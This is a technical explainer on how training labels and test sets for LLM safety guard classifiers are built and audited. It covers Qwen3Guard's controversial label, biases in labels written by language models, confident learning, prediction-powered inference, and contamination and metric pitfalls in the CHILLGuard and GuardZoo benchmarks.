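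1. Split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. Train two classifiers on half A, one strict and one loose, by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples.
3. Have both classifiers label half B.
4. Where they agree, use their label. Where they conflict, label the text "controversial".
5. Swap the halves and repeat, so that half A also gets new labels.

Splitting the data prevents a classifier from repeating labels it has memorised. The ratio of safe to unsafe examples matters because a classifier learns how common each label is. Suppose that after training on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, an ideal classifier gives a text a 0.50 probability of being unsafe. Doubling the safe examples would lower this to 0.33, and doubling the unsafe ones would raise it to 0.67. The two versions would classify the text differently, so it would be controversial. A text that starts at 0.80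 would get 0.67 and 0.89, so both versions would classify it as unsafe.

The technical report appears inconsistent about how the ratio of safe to unsafe examples affects a classifier. In one passage, doubling the safe examples makes a classifier more permissive, as in this calculation. In a later one, the strict classifier is trained on extra safe examples and the loose one on extra unsafe examples. The later passage probably has the two names swapped. This wouldn't change which texts become controversial, because the two classifiers disagree on the same texts whatever they are called.

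A bigger concern is that the procedure finds texts for which classifiers give uncertain predictions, and these may not be the texts that people dispute. A prediction can also be uncertain because the text is unlike the training data or because similar training examples have wrong labels. A result on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, suggests that this matters. Switching the largest model from strict to loose mode lowers F1 by 17 points in English, 28 in Chinese and 45 in Arabic. People may disagree more in some languages than in others, but part of such a large difference probably comes from the classifier.

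The table gives F1 on English prompt benchmarks. The last column is for a version of the 4B model trained without the third label.

| Benchmark | 8B, strict | 8B, loose | 4B, strict | 4B, loose | 4B, no third label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 66.2 | 80.9 | 71.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 67.9 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.9 | 75.3 | 86.1 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.0 | 81.3 | 86.6 |
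| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 99.5 | 96.9 | 99.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 100.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.5 | 84.5 | 87.7 |

Loose mode is much better on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, and strict mode is better on the other five benchmarks. If a user must use one mode throughout, the third label brings no overall gain: the 4B model averages 85.6 in strict mode, 85.1 in loose mode and 85.8 without the label. Choosing the better mode for each benchmark raises the average to 89.4, so the benefit comes from matching the mode to the policy. The Qwen Team doesn't compare this with adjusting the score at which an ordinary two-label classifier flags a text, which might work about as well.

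The two modes are closer on responses, where the largest gap for the 8B model on English benchmarks is about 6 points. The Qwen Team suggests that some prompt datasets label borderline requests as safe because a safe reply is expected, while others label them as unsafe.

After adding the third label, the team tried to remove the remaining errors by label distillation. It split the data in half again and used models trained on one half to improve the labels of the other. Qwen3-32B was the teacher, the model from which the others learn. The report doesn't explain how the team decided when a new label should replace an old one.

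Distillation raised the 4B model's average F1 on prompts by 0.47 points in strict mode and 1.10 in loose mode. On responses, the gains were 0.50 and 0.76. The Qwen Team attributes these gains to the removal of wrong labels. In strict mode, however, the average gain on prompts comes entirely from a 3.3-point rise on ToxicChat, because the changes on the other six benchmarks cancel out. The loose-mode gain on prompts is more convincing because scores rose on all seven benchmarks.

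## How are wrong labels found and corrected?

Every labelling method leaves some wrong labels. In CHILLGuard, for example, about 62,000 labels probably differ from the ones its human annotators would have chosen. The harm to a classifier depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the errors follow a pattern.

### Random and systematic errors

Random errors are equally likely on any text with the same correct label. Suppose a careless labeller flips one label in ten. A text that careful labellers would call harmful with probability *p* then gets the label "harmful" with probability 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*). A classifier trained on enough of these labels learns a probability of 0.18 instead of 0.10, and 0.82 instead of 0.90, but 0.50 stays at 0.50. The errors move its scores towards 0.50 and it needs more training examples, but with a threshold of 0.50 it still flags the same texts.

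Systematic errors depend on a feature of the text. Suppose another labeller is accurate except that it labels half of all harmless texts about landlords "harmful". A text about a landlord with a *p* of 0.10 then gets the label "harmful" with probability 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.55, and the classifier learns to flag it. More labels from the same source only reinforce the error.

Errors can also be skewed towards one label. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's hate labels with human ones. They matched on 86.4% of texts, but the model labelled 748 non-hateful texts as hate and only 270 hateful texts as non-hate. A builder could correct this by raising the classifier's threshold if the skew were the same for every non-hateful text, but totals like these can't show whether it is.

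### The word "you"

Yue's study of news comments documents a systematic error. Yue tested whether comments become more toxic deeper in a reply thread, and whether a model's labels lead to the same answer as human labels. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled all 1.25 million comments. The table compares how often the model and a single human rater flagged comments that the crowd of raters had judged non-toxic.

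| Second-person words in the comment | Claude Haiku | One human rater |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1% | 5.9% |
| Four or more | 50.9% | 10.0% |

Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they".

Commenters often address the person they are replying to. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those that open a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. Haiku's false alarms are therefore concentrated deep in the threads. With each level, toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points according to Haiku's labels but falls by 0.12 points according to the raters' labels.

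The pattern was just as strong among comments that no rater had marked as toxic or insulting in any way. Haiku's flag rate for these rose from 8.3% with no second-person words to 42.9% with four or more. This makes it less likely that comments that say "you" really are ruder and the raters missed it.

All seven models in the study shared the bias. When each flagged as many comments as the crowd did, its false alarms were 3.3 to 5.1 times as common on comments with at least four such words as on comments with none. The effect on the trend varied more, and was largest for Haiku and Claude Sonnet, smaller for four open models, and indistinguishable from zero for Gemma 3. The open models had at most 27 billion parameters, so the study is only weak evidence about frontier models from companies other than Anthropic.

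Better instructions didn't help. Adding a statement to the prompt that addressing someone is not toxic in itself increased Haiku's false rise by 0.26 points per level. Letting the model reason at length added 0.83, and showing it the comment being answered also made the rise larger.

Haiku also over-flagged text containing "you" on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages, by 3 to 8 points when the question matched each dataset's own definition of harm. In conversations between people and chatbots, a second-person word made no difference on average. This bias may therefore matter less for guard models, although other features of those conversations could mislead a labeller.

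### Changing one feature at a time

A link between "you" and false alarms could come from something that tends to accompany the word, such as disagreement. To test whether the word itself was responsible, Yue replaced second-person pronouns with third-person ones in 24,116 comments, changing nothing else. Haiku then labelled the original and edited comments together in shuffled order. The edits removed 67% of the false rise, and all of it when comments were compared within the same thread.

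The reverse edit, changing "they" to "you" in clearly non-toxic replies, raised Haiku's flag rate from 9.8% to 14.6%. Mechanical edits can sound odd, which might affect the labels, so Sonnet also wrote natural paraphrases with the same tone. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the paraphrases that kept "you" and 18.1% of those in the third person.

This is good evidence that the pronoun itself causes many of the false alarms, but nobody checked whether the edits changed the correct label. For example, "You're lecturing a fence post" is arguably ruder than the same remark about somebody else.

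A builder can run this test on any suspected cue, such as a region's name or a pun. The edits should leave the label the same, so a changed label points to a false rule. The paired counterfactuals used in training are different because they change a text's intent and therefore its label. The builder has to suspect a cue before testing it, but can look for candidates by taking texts that people have judged harmless and comparing how often those with and without each common word are flagged.

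### Why kappa can miss a pattern

Suppose 10% of comments are toxic at every thread level from 0 to 6. Two labellers each catch 80% of the toxic comments and wrongly flag 8% of the non-toxic ones on average.

| | Labeller A | Labeller B |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate at level 0 | 8% | 5% |
| False-positive rate at level 6 | 8% | 11% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Reported change in toxicity per level | None | +0.9 points |

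Kappa is the same because it depends on the number of errors, not where they occur. Yue proves that a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 that flags as many comments as the crowd could produce anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

Those extremes are arithmetically possible, but among the labellers in the study, a higher kappa usually went with a smaller distortion. The language models' kappas were 0.33 or less, compared with 0.43 for a single rater, so an ordinary kappa check would have cast doubt on all of them. It would not have helped much in choosing between them, because when all seven flagged as many comments as the crowd, the two Claude models had the highest kappas and distorted the trend most.

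A standard correction for labelling errors can make a measured trend less accurate. Errors unrelated to a comment's position multiply the trend by recall minus the false-positive rate, which is about 0.46 for Haiku, so researchers divide the measured trend by that number. But most of the rise in Haiku's labels came from errors that do depend on position, and the division enlarged that rise from 0.93 points to 2.02.

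### From biased labels to a biased classifier

Yue measured conclusions about conversations and did not train a classifier on Haiku's labels. Such a classifier would probably inherit the bias, because "you" helps predict those labels and a classifier learns whatever predicts its labels.

The closest direct evidence comes from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), in which small classifiers were trained to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. The classifiers' errors depended on which model had supplied the labels. Only training on GPT-5.2's labels produced the same balance of false alarms and misses as training on human labels. Classifiers trained on other models' labels flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition.

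Model labels can still be useful. In the same study, classifiers trained on 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2, which cost $28, did better on human-labelled test comments than classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. They did better only when GPT-5.2 answered two narrow questions: whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrays them negatively. With one broad question, GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2% of comments hostile instead of 21.8%.

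### Confident learning

Confident learning searches for wrong labels by comparing each label with the prediction of a classifier that never saw it. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set out the method:

1. Split the dataset into, say, four parts. Train a classifier on three and have it predict the fourth, then rotate until every text has a prediction.
2. For each label, average the predicted probability of that label over the texts that carry it. The average is the label's threshold.
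3. Mark a text as suspect if the probability of the other label reaches the other label's threshold.
4. Use the counts to estimate how many labels are wrong, then remove the suspects or have people review them.

Here is a dataset of eight texts with invented predictions.

| Text | Given label | Probability of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "People from that town are thieves, so don't hire them" | Harmful | 0.95 | Label supported |
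| "Write a letter turning down a tenant because she comes from that province" | Harmful | 0.85 | Label supported |
| "Why are landlords right to refuse people from that province?" | Harmful | 0.80 | Label supported |
| "Landlords may not turn away tenants because they come from that province" | Harmful | 0.20 | Suspect |
| "The noodles in that province are superb" | Harmless | 0.05 | Label supported |
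| "How do I bleed the radiator in a rented flat?" | Harmless | 0.10 | Label supported |
| "Our new colleague is from that town. I've bought a lock for my drawer" | Harmless | 0.40 | Undecided |
| "No tenants from that province" | Harmless | 0.75 | Suspect |

The threshold for "harmful" is (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.80 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.70. The threshold for "harmless" is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.675. The rule about landlords has a 0.80 probability of being harmless, which is above 0.675, so its label is suspect. The refusal to take tenants has a 0.75 probability of being harmful, which is above 0.70, so its label is suspect too. The remark about the drawer reaches neither threshold.

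The method estimates the number of wrong labels by scaling up the counts of suspect texts. One of the four texts labelled harmful is suspect. One of the three decided texts labelled harmless is also suspect, which scales to 1.3 out of four. The estimate is therefore 2.3 wrong labels out of eight.

Using averages as thresholds works better than a fixed threshold of 0.5 when harm is rare. A classifier that has seen few harmful texts may give even clear ones a probability of only 0.30, which lowers the average and therefore the threshold. But implicit harm, like the remark about the drawer, tends to get middling scores, so the method can easily miss it.

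Confident learning also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the correct label. Haiku's errors break this assumption because they also depend on a comment's wording. A classifier trained on Haiku's labels would learn to associate "you" with toxicity and predict "toxic" for friendly comments that use the word often. The prediction would match the wrong label, so the method would not flag the error. Splitting the data doesn't help, because every part has the same bias.

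*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used confident learning to select labels for people to review. According to *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026), the reviewers found an average error rate of 3.4% across ten popular test sets. This figure excludes any errors that confident learning did not flag.

Confident learning can miss many wrong labels. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed a collection of 400,000 scanned pages sorted into types such as letters and invoices. They found that 11.8% of the test labels were wrong. Confident learning estimated 2.0% to 6.0%, and with default settings it found fewer than a quarter of the errors. Across the whole collection, 31.3% of the "letter" labels were wrong, compared with 1.5% of the "resume" labels. With so many errors in one category, the classifier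 had presumably learned some of them as if they were correct.

Dataset cartography tracks a model's predictions for each example during training, on the theory that wrong labels are harder to learn. Influence methods compare gradients, which describe how learning an example would change the model, to estimate whether the example helps or hurts predictions on a trusted set. Training on one example improves predictions on another if their gradients point in similar directions, and worsens them if the directions are opposite.

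*SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) used influence to filter SafeWatch, a set of videos that models had labelled for safety. The paper describes the 48,000 videos it kept as 2.4% of the original 2 million, but only about 121,000 were public, so the filter kept about 40% of the videos available to it. The result depends heavily on the trusted set, because if its labels have the same bias as the training labels, the filter will count the biased examples as helpful.

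### Relabelling with a stronger model

A builder can also have a stronger model relabel the whole dataset. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) did this for a guard model in *Protect* because many labels in their source datasets seemed to be based on keywords rather than context. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out its reasoning and proposed a new label for each of 48,218 texts.

Gemini changed 20.9% of the labels. Of these changes, 9,738 were from "violation" to "acceptable" and only 341 were the reverse. If the published totals describe the final labels, Gemini changed about 32% of the texts originally marked as violations to "acceptable". For images, the stated policy was to keep every violation label, yet the statistics list 2,104 changes to "acceptable". These may be proposed changes that the researchers rejected.

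The changes could be lopsided because keyword labels had raised many false alarms, or because Gemini missed implicit harm. Both are plausible, since one source was ToxiGen, whose statements are mostly implicit and whose labels are sometimes wrong. Avinash and colleagues audited samples of the changes but did not report how many were correct.

*Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses GPT-4o to relabel only the training posts that contributed most to a classifier's mistakes. This is cheaper than relabelling every post, but GPT-4o's label still replaces the human one whenever they differ.

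A stronger model can introduce a bias that the old labels didn't have. If a builder had used Haiku to relabel the news comments, it would have marked as toxic more than 200,000 that the raters had judged non-toxic. Before accepting a model's changes, a builder should have people check a random sample of those from toxic to non-toxic and another of those from non-toxic to toxic. The builder should also test how the model's labels change when a single feature of a text is edited.

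### Examples that every model gets wrong

Builders often look for hard examples by collecting the ones that current classifiers appear to get wrong. This can also pick up mislabelled examples, because a correct prediction counts as an error when the label is wrong.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, counted the wrong labels among the validation images that classifiers missed in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Guo could do this because people had relabelled all 50,000 validation images.

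| Images | Share of the set | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% |
| Missed by one standard classifier | About 25% | 28% |
| Missed by all 66 classifiers | 3.8% | 61% |

Wrong labels accumulate among the images that every classifier fails on, because most correctly labelled images are classified correctly by at least one. None of the 66 classifiers matched the label on about 21% of the wrongly labelled images, compared with 1.7% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the images left at the end were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which are the ones a dataset builder would want.

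This doesn't have to ruin a dataset. ImageNet-A also consists of images that a classifier got wrong, but one annotator estimated its error rate at about 10%, no higher than ImageNet's. People selected clear images after the automatic step, which probably removed many of the errors.

Guo's numbers come from photographs, and the rate may differ in harmful-content datasets. The mechanism should be the same, though, and CHILLGuard's training loop probably concentrates drifted labels in this way.

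Repeated failure is therefore a good reason to have a person check a label, but not to flip it automatically, because models often make the same mistakes. All seven models that over-flag "you" might fail on the same friendly comment even though its label, "harmless", is correct. Such a comment is also an especially useful training example.

### Correcting a total from a human-labelled sample

Even without finding every wrong label, a builder can measure how far the labels are off on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the model's labels for the whole dataset and have people label a random sample. For the share of harmful texts, the estimate is

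corrected share = share the model labels harmful − average of (model's label − human label) in the sample,

where "harmful" counts as 1 and "harmless" as 0. The table applies this to two invented datasets of 100,000 texts, with 1,000 human labels each. The second model makes errors at about Haiku's rates.

| | Fairly accurate model | Model that over-flags |
|---|---|---|
| Model's "harmful" labels, whole dataset | 36.0% | 22.0% |
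| Sample: only the model says "harmful" | 60 | 170 |
| Sample: only the person says "harmful" | 20 | 26 |
| Average error | (60 − 20) / 1,000 = 4.0 points | (170 − 26) / 1,000 = 14.4 points |
| Corrected share, with 95% interval | 32.0% ± 1.8 | 7.6% ± 2.6 |
| Interval from the human labels alone | ± 2.9 | ± 1.6 |

In the first dataset, the model's labels make 1,000 human labels as informative as about 2,700. In the second, the corrected share is still right on average, but the model makes so many errors that the builder would do better to use only the human labels. A later version of the method, PPI++, gives less weight to the model's labels when they help little.

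People can label some kinds of text at a higher rate than others, as long as the builder knows the rates and weights the results to match. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), an automatic validator flagged labels that were probably wrong, and people corrected them. Reviewers then checked 5,000 conversations that the validator had passed. They found 4 errors among the 4,800 labelled non-toxic and 7 among the 200 labelled toxic. These 11 errors are 0.22% of the sample, but the study estimates an error rate of 0.105% for all passed conversations. The two rates are consistent if only about 0.6% of all passed conversations were labelled toxic, compared with 4% of the sample.

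Without such weighting, a comparison can mislead. Hakimi and colleagues note that GPT-5.2 labelled 21.8% of their whole collection hostile, close to the 21.7% that people found in the evaluation set. But they had added extra comments to that set that GPT-5.2 had labelled hostile in an earlier round. The true share in the whole collection is therefore probably below 21.7%, which would mean that GPT-5.2 labels too many comments hostile.

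The correction also treats the human labels as right. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), which introduced a similar method called design-based supervised learning, lists this as a limitation. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, add a second correction. Annotators label the whole sample and an expert labels a random part of it. The expert's labels correct the annotators', which then correct the model's. In their tests, this reduced the typical error of the estimate by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone. The expert must label some texts on which the annotators agree.

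### Choosing which texts people label

A uniform sample works well for estimating the overall share of harmful texts, but less well for a trend that depends heavily on a few of them. Yue designed a method called Threadsafe for such trends. It uses a tenth of the human labels on a pilot sample and trains a model on them to predict the remaining labels. It then draws more comments in four rounds, favouring those that could change the trend most and whose labels are hardest to predict, while giving every comment some chance of selection.

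For each comment that people label, Threadsafe divides the prediction error by the comment's chance of being selected. If a comment had a 5% chance, its error counts 20 times, to represent similar comments that nobody labelled. The estimated trend is therefore right on average, even if the original labeller is badly biased.

Yue compared the methods on datasets that people had already labelled in full, so the true trends were known. The table covers several trends, such as toxicity by reply level and by thread size.

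| | PPI++ | Threadsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Uniform | Favours influential, uncertain comments |
| Basis for predictions | The model's labels | The model's scores, other classifiers and the comment's place in the thread |
| 95% intervals that contain the true value, with 250 human labels | 89% on average, 55% at worst | 95% on average, 92% at worst |
| Width of intervals for trends, with 1,000 to 8,000 human labels | 1 | 0.63 |

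PPI++ does worst on trends in thread size, where comments in small threads carry most of the weight and a uniform sample of 250 contains few of them. Some of Threadsafe's advantage comes from its better predictions, so a fairer comparison is with design-based supervised learning given the same predictions and a uniform sample. Threadsafe's intervals were 0.75 times as wide as those from design-based supervised learning. For estimating a single overall percentage, the simpler method is probably good enough.

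With 1,000 human labels, Threadsafe's typical margin of error for the reply-level trend was 0.54 points, small enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93. With 8,000 labels, the margin was still 0.16 points, too wide to distinguish the raters' slight fall from no trend.

These methods correct totals and trends but don't fix individual labels. In the first invented dataset, the builder learns that about 32% of the texts are harmful, but roughly 8,000 labels are still wrong and the sample has identified only 80 of them. The corrected values for single texts can't be used as labels either. If a comment has a predicted probability of 0.30, a 5% chance of selection and a human label of "toxic", it enters Threadsafe's total as 0.30 + 0.70 / 0.05 = 14.3, which makes sense only as part of a sum. To repair the training set, the builder still has to relabel rows, but can use the audit to choose which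 categories and sources people should relabel first.

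## How should the test set be built, and what do its scores show?

A test score's reliability depends on how well the test data is separated from the training data, how varied its sources are, and how accurate its labels are. The score also depends on the share of harmful items, which is usually far higher in a test set than in real traffic. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, notes that there is no common standard for evaluating guard models. The main score in its own comparison is an average F1 over three public datasets, and F1 can change a lot when only the mix of harmful and harmless items changes.

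### The share of harmful items

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

| Share of harmful texts | Precision | F1 | F1 of a classifier that flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The classifier is equally good in every row. A classifier with an F1 of 0.92 on a balanced test set can therefore be used in a service where 11 of every 12 flags are false alarms.

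The last column matters when a test set is mostly harmful. Hu (2026) balances harmful and harmless items in a benchmark for safety classifiers because a model can score well on a harmful-only benchmark by flagging everything. Two of the seven benchmarks in the HaloGuard comparison, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts. Most guard models score above 97 on both, which shows that they recognise blatant requests, but neither benchmark measures false alarms. The two benchmarks still make up two-sevenths of every model's average.

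Recall alone can't distinguish a good classifier from one that blocks every text. When one text in 200 is harmful, the example classifier blocks 11 harmless texts for each harmful one it catches. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which tests 14 guard models on 79,331 items, argues that recall is the critical measure because missed harm is the greater risk. That may be right for a single text about a weapon.

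A test set doesn't have to copy the real share, though. In a test of 1,000 items with one in 20 harmful, recall would rest on 50 items and have a margin of error of about 8 points. With 500 harmful items the margin is under 3. It is more efficient to test on a balanced set, report recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f* separately, and let each user calculate F1 for their own share of harmful texts, π:

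F1 = 2π*r* / (π(1 + *r*) + (1 − π)*f*).

This works only if the harmless test items resemble the user's harmless traffic. A classifier might flag 2% of everyday requests and 30% of hard negatives, and a test set whose harmless items are all hard negatives would give an *f* of 30%. Builders should report the two rates separately. Hu releases every model's decision on every item, which lets others do these calculations.

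### What is in CHILLGuardTest

CHILLGuard's test prompts come from three sources.

| Source | Prompts | Share of the test set | Labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompts | 31,961 | 61.8% | 44.6% |
| Retrieval | 18,600 | 35.9% | 56.7% |
| Unaltered real prompts | 1,184 | 2.3% | 21.5% |
| Total | 51,745 | 100% | 48.4% |

Nearly 98% of the test prompts came from the same rewriting and retrieval procedures that produced part of the training data, and the same jury labelled both sets.

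The builders also fixed the mix of categories. There are exactly 800 unsafe rewritten and retrieval prompts for each of the 31 categories, so violations of "honor rights" count as much as violence and pornography. This helps to find weak categories, but the overall score doesn't measure performance on the mix of prompts an actual service would receive. Even the 21.5% among real prompts is probably not a natural rate, because there are exactly 30 safe ones per category.

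On this test set, the largest CHILLGuard model has an F1 of 89.77, and the strict version of Qwen3Guard-8B has 77.44. A classifier that flagged every prompt would score 65.2, and nine of the 13 rival configurations score lower than that. Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard, for example, both score about 51. These models evidently miss much of what the jury labelled unsafe, presumably in part because they fail to understand indirect Chinese and in part because they follow different policies.

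Yu and colleagues don't report recall and the false-positive rate separately. If misses and false alarms are equal in number, CHILLGuard's recall is 90% and it flags 9.6% of safe prompts. If one prompt in 20 were unsafe, its F1 would be about 48, and two of every three prompts it flagged would be safe. Everyday prompts may be easier to classify than the safe ones in this test, so its F1 in practice could be higher.

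### What a duplicate check can miss

Yu and colleagues compared every test prompt with all 405,007 training prompts. They measured each pair's Jaccard similarity, which is the number of 8-grams (runs of eight consecutive words or characters) that the two prompts share, divided by the number of different 8-grams across both. They found no exact duplicates and no pair with a similarity of 0.9 or more. For 70.8% of test prompts, the most similar training prompt scored below 0.1. They conclude that the two sets are effectively independent.

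The 0.9 threshold catches only nearly identical prompts. "Write a letter turning down a tenant because she comes from that province" contains six runs of eight words (8-grams), and all six include "tenant". Changing that word to "lodger" lowers the similarity from 1 to 0. Chinese 8-grams are more likely to be runs of characters, which makes the check somewhat more sensitive, but if one character in the middle of a 30-character prompt changes, the two versions share only 15 of their 31 distinct 8-grams, a similarity of 0.48.

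The other published figure, that 70.8% of test prompts have an overlap below 0.1, is more informative but less reassuring. Each of the remaining 29.2%, about 15,000 prompts, shares at least a tenth of its 8-grams with a single training prompt. Some of these matches will be stock phrases, but others may be different versions of the same text.

Such versions are likely because the 109,312 rewritten prompts came from at most 43,045 source prompts, an average of at least 2.5 rewrites per source. About 29% of the rewrites went into the test set. If the builders divided them at random, a test prompt whose source had three rewrites would have a 91% chance of having at least one other rewrite of that source in the training set. One rewrite might replace a sensitive word with a pun and another might make the request hypothetical, so they would share few 8-grams but have the same subject, intent and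 label. Yu and colleagues say that no prompt appears in both sets, but they don't say whether they kept all rewrites of a source in the same set.

Using the same methods to build the training and test sets causes a similar problem. Only the methods for unsafe prompts use wordplay, so both sets have the same imbalance, and a classifier that treats every pun as unsafe would lose few points on CHILLGuardTest.

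*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a better way to split a dataset. Its builders group everything that descends from one concept (the original prompt, its harmless twin, its disguised versions and all the translations) and assign the whole group to training, validation or testing. These groups are easy to form if the builder records where each prompt came from, but very hard to reconstruct afterwards by comparing strings. Prompts in different groups can still share templates. To avoid that overlap, a builder has to test on prompts made by a method, or collected from a source, that contributed nothing to training.

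### Agreement with the jury and agreement with people

CHILLGuard's score of 89.77 measures agreement with the jury, whose labels match those of human annotators on only 86.4% of prompts. If the model's errors are again evenly split, it matches the jury on about 90% of the test set. Its agreement with people could then be anywhere from 76% to 96%. It would be 96% if the model matched people every time it disagreed with the jury, and 76% if it repeated all the jury's mistakes and added its own. The top of this range is unlikely because a model trained on the jury's labels has probably learned some of the jury's mistakes.

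The existing human labels can't settle the question, because the 1,000 prompts that annotators labelled came from the whole dataset and only about 113 of them should be test prompts. It would be more useful to have people label the 1,184 real prompts and publish the scores on those alone. With about 254 unsafe prompts, the margin of error on a recall of 90% would be just under 4 percentage points.

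### Results on outside benchmarks

Yu and colleagues also tested the models on prompts from five other datasets, translating those that weren't already in Chinese. The table gives F1. (The published average implies the 56.5.)

| Test set | CHILLGuard-8B | Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | PolyGuard-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHILLGuardTest | 89.8 | 77.4 | 73.8 |
| PolyGuardPrompts | 84.8 | 80.3 | 86.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 80.3 | 73.1 | 83.5 |
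| ChineseSafe | 77.4 | 59.8 | 68.1 |
| SafetyPrompts | 73.4 | 58.5 | 63.8 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 56.5 | 27.2 | 27.6 |

CHILLGuard averages 74.5 on the five outside sets, 15 points less than on its own test set, CHILLGuardTest. But its lead over Qwen3Guard is larger on the outside sets, at nearly 15 points compared with 12 on CHILLGuardTest, which is good evidence that CHILLGuard learned more than the quirks of its own test set.

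Two of the five outside sets, PolyGuardPrompts and WildGuardTest, are not really outside tests, because more than half of CHILLGuard's training examples come from PolyGuard's Chinese data, and PolyGuard's builders drew on the WildGuard dataset. PolyGuard beats CHILLGuard only on these two sets, but Yu and colleagues state that their model consistently outperforms all baselines. The original Do-Not-Answer set contains only questions that a model should decline. If the translated version does too, CHILLGuard's score means a recall of 39%, compared with 16% for Qwen3Guard, and a classifier could reach the higher recall simply by flagging more questions.

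ChineseSafe and SafetyPrompts are the most useful of the five. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five other guard models on CHILLGuard's training set and tested them on both.

| Guard model | SafetyPrompts, before and after | ChineseSafe, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B, strict | 43.4 → 63.9 | 47.0 → 69.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 58.5 → 64.6 | 59.8 → 69.1 |
| WildGuard-7B | 54.3 → 66.4 | 51.3 → 64.6 |
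| Llama Guard 3 8B | 60.3 → 64.2 | 59.0 → 67.7 |
| NemoGuard-8B | 43.1 → 64.2 | 44.3 → 68.4 |
| CHILLGuard-8B | 73.4 | 77.4 |

All five models improved, by an average of 13 points on SafetyPrompts and 16 on ChineseSafe. The weakest models improved most, and all five ended up with similar scores. This is the best evidence that the dataset is useful, because neither test set came from CHILLGuard's pipeline and the gains don't depend on one model.

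Without false-positive rates, we can't tell whether fine-tuning on CHILLGuard's data taught the five models to recognise more harm or only to flag more. If about half the items in these test sets are harmful, a classifier that flagged everything would score 67, roughly where the models ended up. Yu and colleagues also don't describe checking for duplicates between their training data and the outside benchmarks, although 70% of the training data came from public collections.

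CHILLGuard-8B remains at least 7 points ahead of the fine-tuned models, and Yu and colleagues credit its generator-classifier loop for the lead. But CHILLGuard also trained on the loop's extra text and started from a general Qwen3 model, not a guard model. Yu and colleagues trained a version without the loop, which would be the right comparison, but they report its score only on CHILLGuardTest. They also tested the version without the rewritten prompts only on that test set.

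### Holding out whole sources

The GuardZoo benchmark offers a harder test of generalisation. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* held out all 6,663 conversations from two of the benchmark's nine sources, ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, and split the rest into 80% for training and 20% for testing. A fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-8B scored an F1 of 91.26 on new conversations from the seven sources used in training and 36.94 on those from the held-out ones.

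A change in the share of harmful conversations could explain the fall. A change of policy shouldn't, because everything in GuardZoo was relabelled under one policy. The paper doesn't give the harmful share for the held-out and familiar sources separately, but accuracy and F1 together put limits on it. On the held-out sources, the model classified 81.45% of conversations correctly, so it made 18.6 errors per 100 conversations. Combined with that error rate, its F1 of 36.94 implies that it caught 5.4 harmful conversations per 100. Even if all 18.6 errors were missed harmful conversations, the harmful total would be only 24 per 100. Another model, ShieldGemma-9B, caught 15.4 per 100 on the same conversations, so the total is at least 15.4. The same reasoning, with GuardZoo's overall count of 16,423 unsafe conversations, gives the figures for the familiar sources.

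| Qwen3Guard-8B after fine-tuning | Familiar sources | Held-out sources |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.0% | 81.5% |
| F1 | 91.3 | 36.9 |
| Share of harmful conversations | 57–60% | 15–24% |
| Recall | At least 96% | 23–35% |
| False-positive rate | 22–26% | At most 10% |

If only the share of harmful examples had changed, with recall and the false-positive rate held constant, F1 would have fallen to between 61 and 71. The change in share therefore accounts for 20 to 30 of the 54 points lost. The rest comes from lower recall, because the model caught nearly all the harmful text from sources it was trained on but at most about a third from new sources.

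In the first column, the model scored an F1 of 91 even though it wrongly flagged about a quarter of harmless conversations. The score stayed high because a large share of the test items were harmful.

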